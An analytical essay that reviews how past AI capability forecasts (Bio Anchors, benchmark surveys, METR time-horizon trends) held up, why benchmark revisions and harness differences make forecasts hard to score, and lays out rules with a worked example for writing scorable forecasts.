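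Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, published in Planned Obsolescence at the same time, has held up better. She predicted a top score of 169 at the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and if the record keeps rising at its usual 14 points a year, it would reach about 170 by then. The index forecast mostly extended a steady trend, while the horizon forecast depended on whether a recent speed-up would last.

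### The biological-anchors model

Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* is the best-known long-range forecast based on compute. It estimated how much compute human-level AI would need and when developers could afford it, which gave dates centred on the 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved the estimate to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, finds that most of the report's premises held up, including the importance of scaling, but that its predicted dates were about twenty years too late.

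The review attributes the error mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress. There was little evidence on this in 2020. In image recognition, the compute needed to match an older system had halved about every 16 months, but that rate was based on six data points. Over ten years, that rate cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 180, while a threefold efficiency gain each year, which is close to more recent estimates, cuts it by a factor of about 59,000.

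Another possible explanation, suggested by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure largely determined the forecast date in advance. If the estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, other inputs might have been adjusted to keep the date respectable. Nobody can test this now, but forecasters can guard against it by committing to their inputs before they calculate the date.

The verdict of "twenty years too late" is also provisional. Human-level AI in the report's sense has not arrived, so the review compares an old forecast with newer ones. Any verdict on *AI 2027* is provisional too, because its most important predictions concern 2027 and later.

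### Whether trends beat experts

Neither approach was clearly more accurate on the benchmarks that both covered. The trend method was slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. A forecast of no change would have missed by 47 points on Cybench, so both approaches did much better there. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have missed by 9 points, compared with 7 for the survey and 6 for the trend method, so neither did much better.

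For time horizons, extending a simple trend would have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts. Redwood Research puts the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months. Extending that pace from the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 30 hours for September 2026, which is closer to Astra's 40 hours than the result from Greenblatt's 170-day trend. Cotra had also given weight to the slower long-run pace. But this comparison uses hindsight to choose the trend. At the start of 2025 there were also good arguments for very fast growth, and a forecaster who followed them would have been wrong in August 2025.

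Expert forecasts are also hard to separate from trend forecasts, because many of the survey's respondents were extending trends themselves. The record suggests starting from a trend when a benchmark has a long series of results, and relying more on judgment when the series is short or training methods have just changed. But judgment can fail in those cases too. No trend or expert forecast in Steinhardt's first contest came close to Minerva's score on MATH.

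### What makes forecasts hard to score

When Epoch AI scored the survey, it doubted that bad problems had kept the SWE-bench Verified score at 81%, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all the rest of the 500 would score about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

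Epoch AI also released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Corrections like this can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. If 20 of 100 problems have wrong answer keys and a model solves 60 of the other 80, removing the faulty problems raises its score from 60% to 75%. The survey's nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath therefore applies to the old version.

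Forecasts are harder to check when the tests change. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median forecast's error. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's January 2026 switch to new tasks for measuring time horizons among its reasons for moving its dates earlier, so part of that shift came from a change in measurement.

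A model's benchmark score depends partly on the harness used to run it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness used by Pimpale and colleagues and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a separate forecast of 54% for the simple harness, and this forecast can't be checked against the public record score of 80.9%. On FrontierMath, the survey's starting score came from OpenAI's evaluation of o3, while the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was only 18.7%.

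The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had published results for them. Unreleased models can also give an unfair advantage to forecasters who know their scores. One participant in the 2022 contests withdrew from the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

Unclear wording can make a forecast hard to score. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of Steinhardt disagreed about whether such a result should count in later rounds. A comment on the Metaculus question had ruled out calculators, but the question's text had not. Cotra had a similar problem with a forecast that AI probably wouldn't write a publishable mathematics paper in 2026. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions,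 with proofs that a computer could check, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the papers. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) calls the result ambiguous but says AI had beaten the forecast in spirit.

Questions about people's opinions need particular care, because a forecast that 30% of experts will call progress rapid can be mistaken for a 30% chance that progress will be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on LEAP, its panel of AI experts, after an error of this kind (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*).

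### How to write a forecast that can be scored

Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement, since a score depends on the test version, harness, budget and scoring procedure as well as on the model. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so a longer forecast also needs a plan for replacing its test. A forecast that someone else can score should therefore do the following:

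1. Name the metric and its version, and say what happens if the test changes or can no longer measure the best models.
2. State the harness and the budget for each attempt.
3. Set a deadline, and say which models count and who must publish the result.
4. Give a distribution, such as a median with a 10th and a 90th percentile.
5. Name a simple baseline that the forecast is meant to beat.
6. Say in advance what evidence would change it, and by how much.

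Take the vague claim "AI agents will soon be able to do a month of a programmer's work." It gives no date, success rate or test. A version that follows the rules, with percentiles chosen only for illustration, might read:

> The median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon of any model publicly released by 31 December 2027 is 400 hours, with a 10% chance of less than 150 hours and a 10% chance of more than 1,200. The result will be the estimate METR publishes by 31 March 2028, using its November 2026 task set and standard harness and spending no more per attempt than a person would earn for the task. If METR gives only a lower limit, that limit counts. If METR drops the task set, its last estimate on that set counts. The baseline is a doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, which gives about 850 hours. If no model has passed 105 hours by the end of June 2027, the median falls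 to 190 hours.

A seven-month doubling time would put the horizon at 105 and 190 hours on those two dates, respectively. In the forecast, a lower limit counts as a result because discarding such cases would remove those with the fastest progress.

Suppose the result is 300 hours. The median of 400 is off by 0.4 doublings and the baseline by 1.5, so the forecast beat its baseline. The result is also inside the 80% range, but one success is weak evidence that the forecaster's ranges are the right width. If they are, about eight of ten independent forecasts should have ranges that contain the result, and five or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time. The ten should cover different kinds of progress, because forecasts that rely on the same trend tend to fail together.
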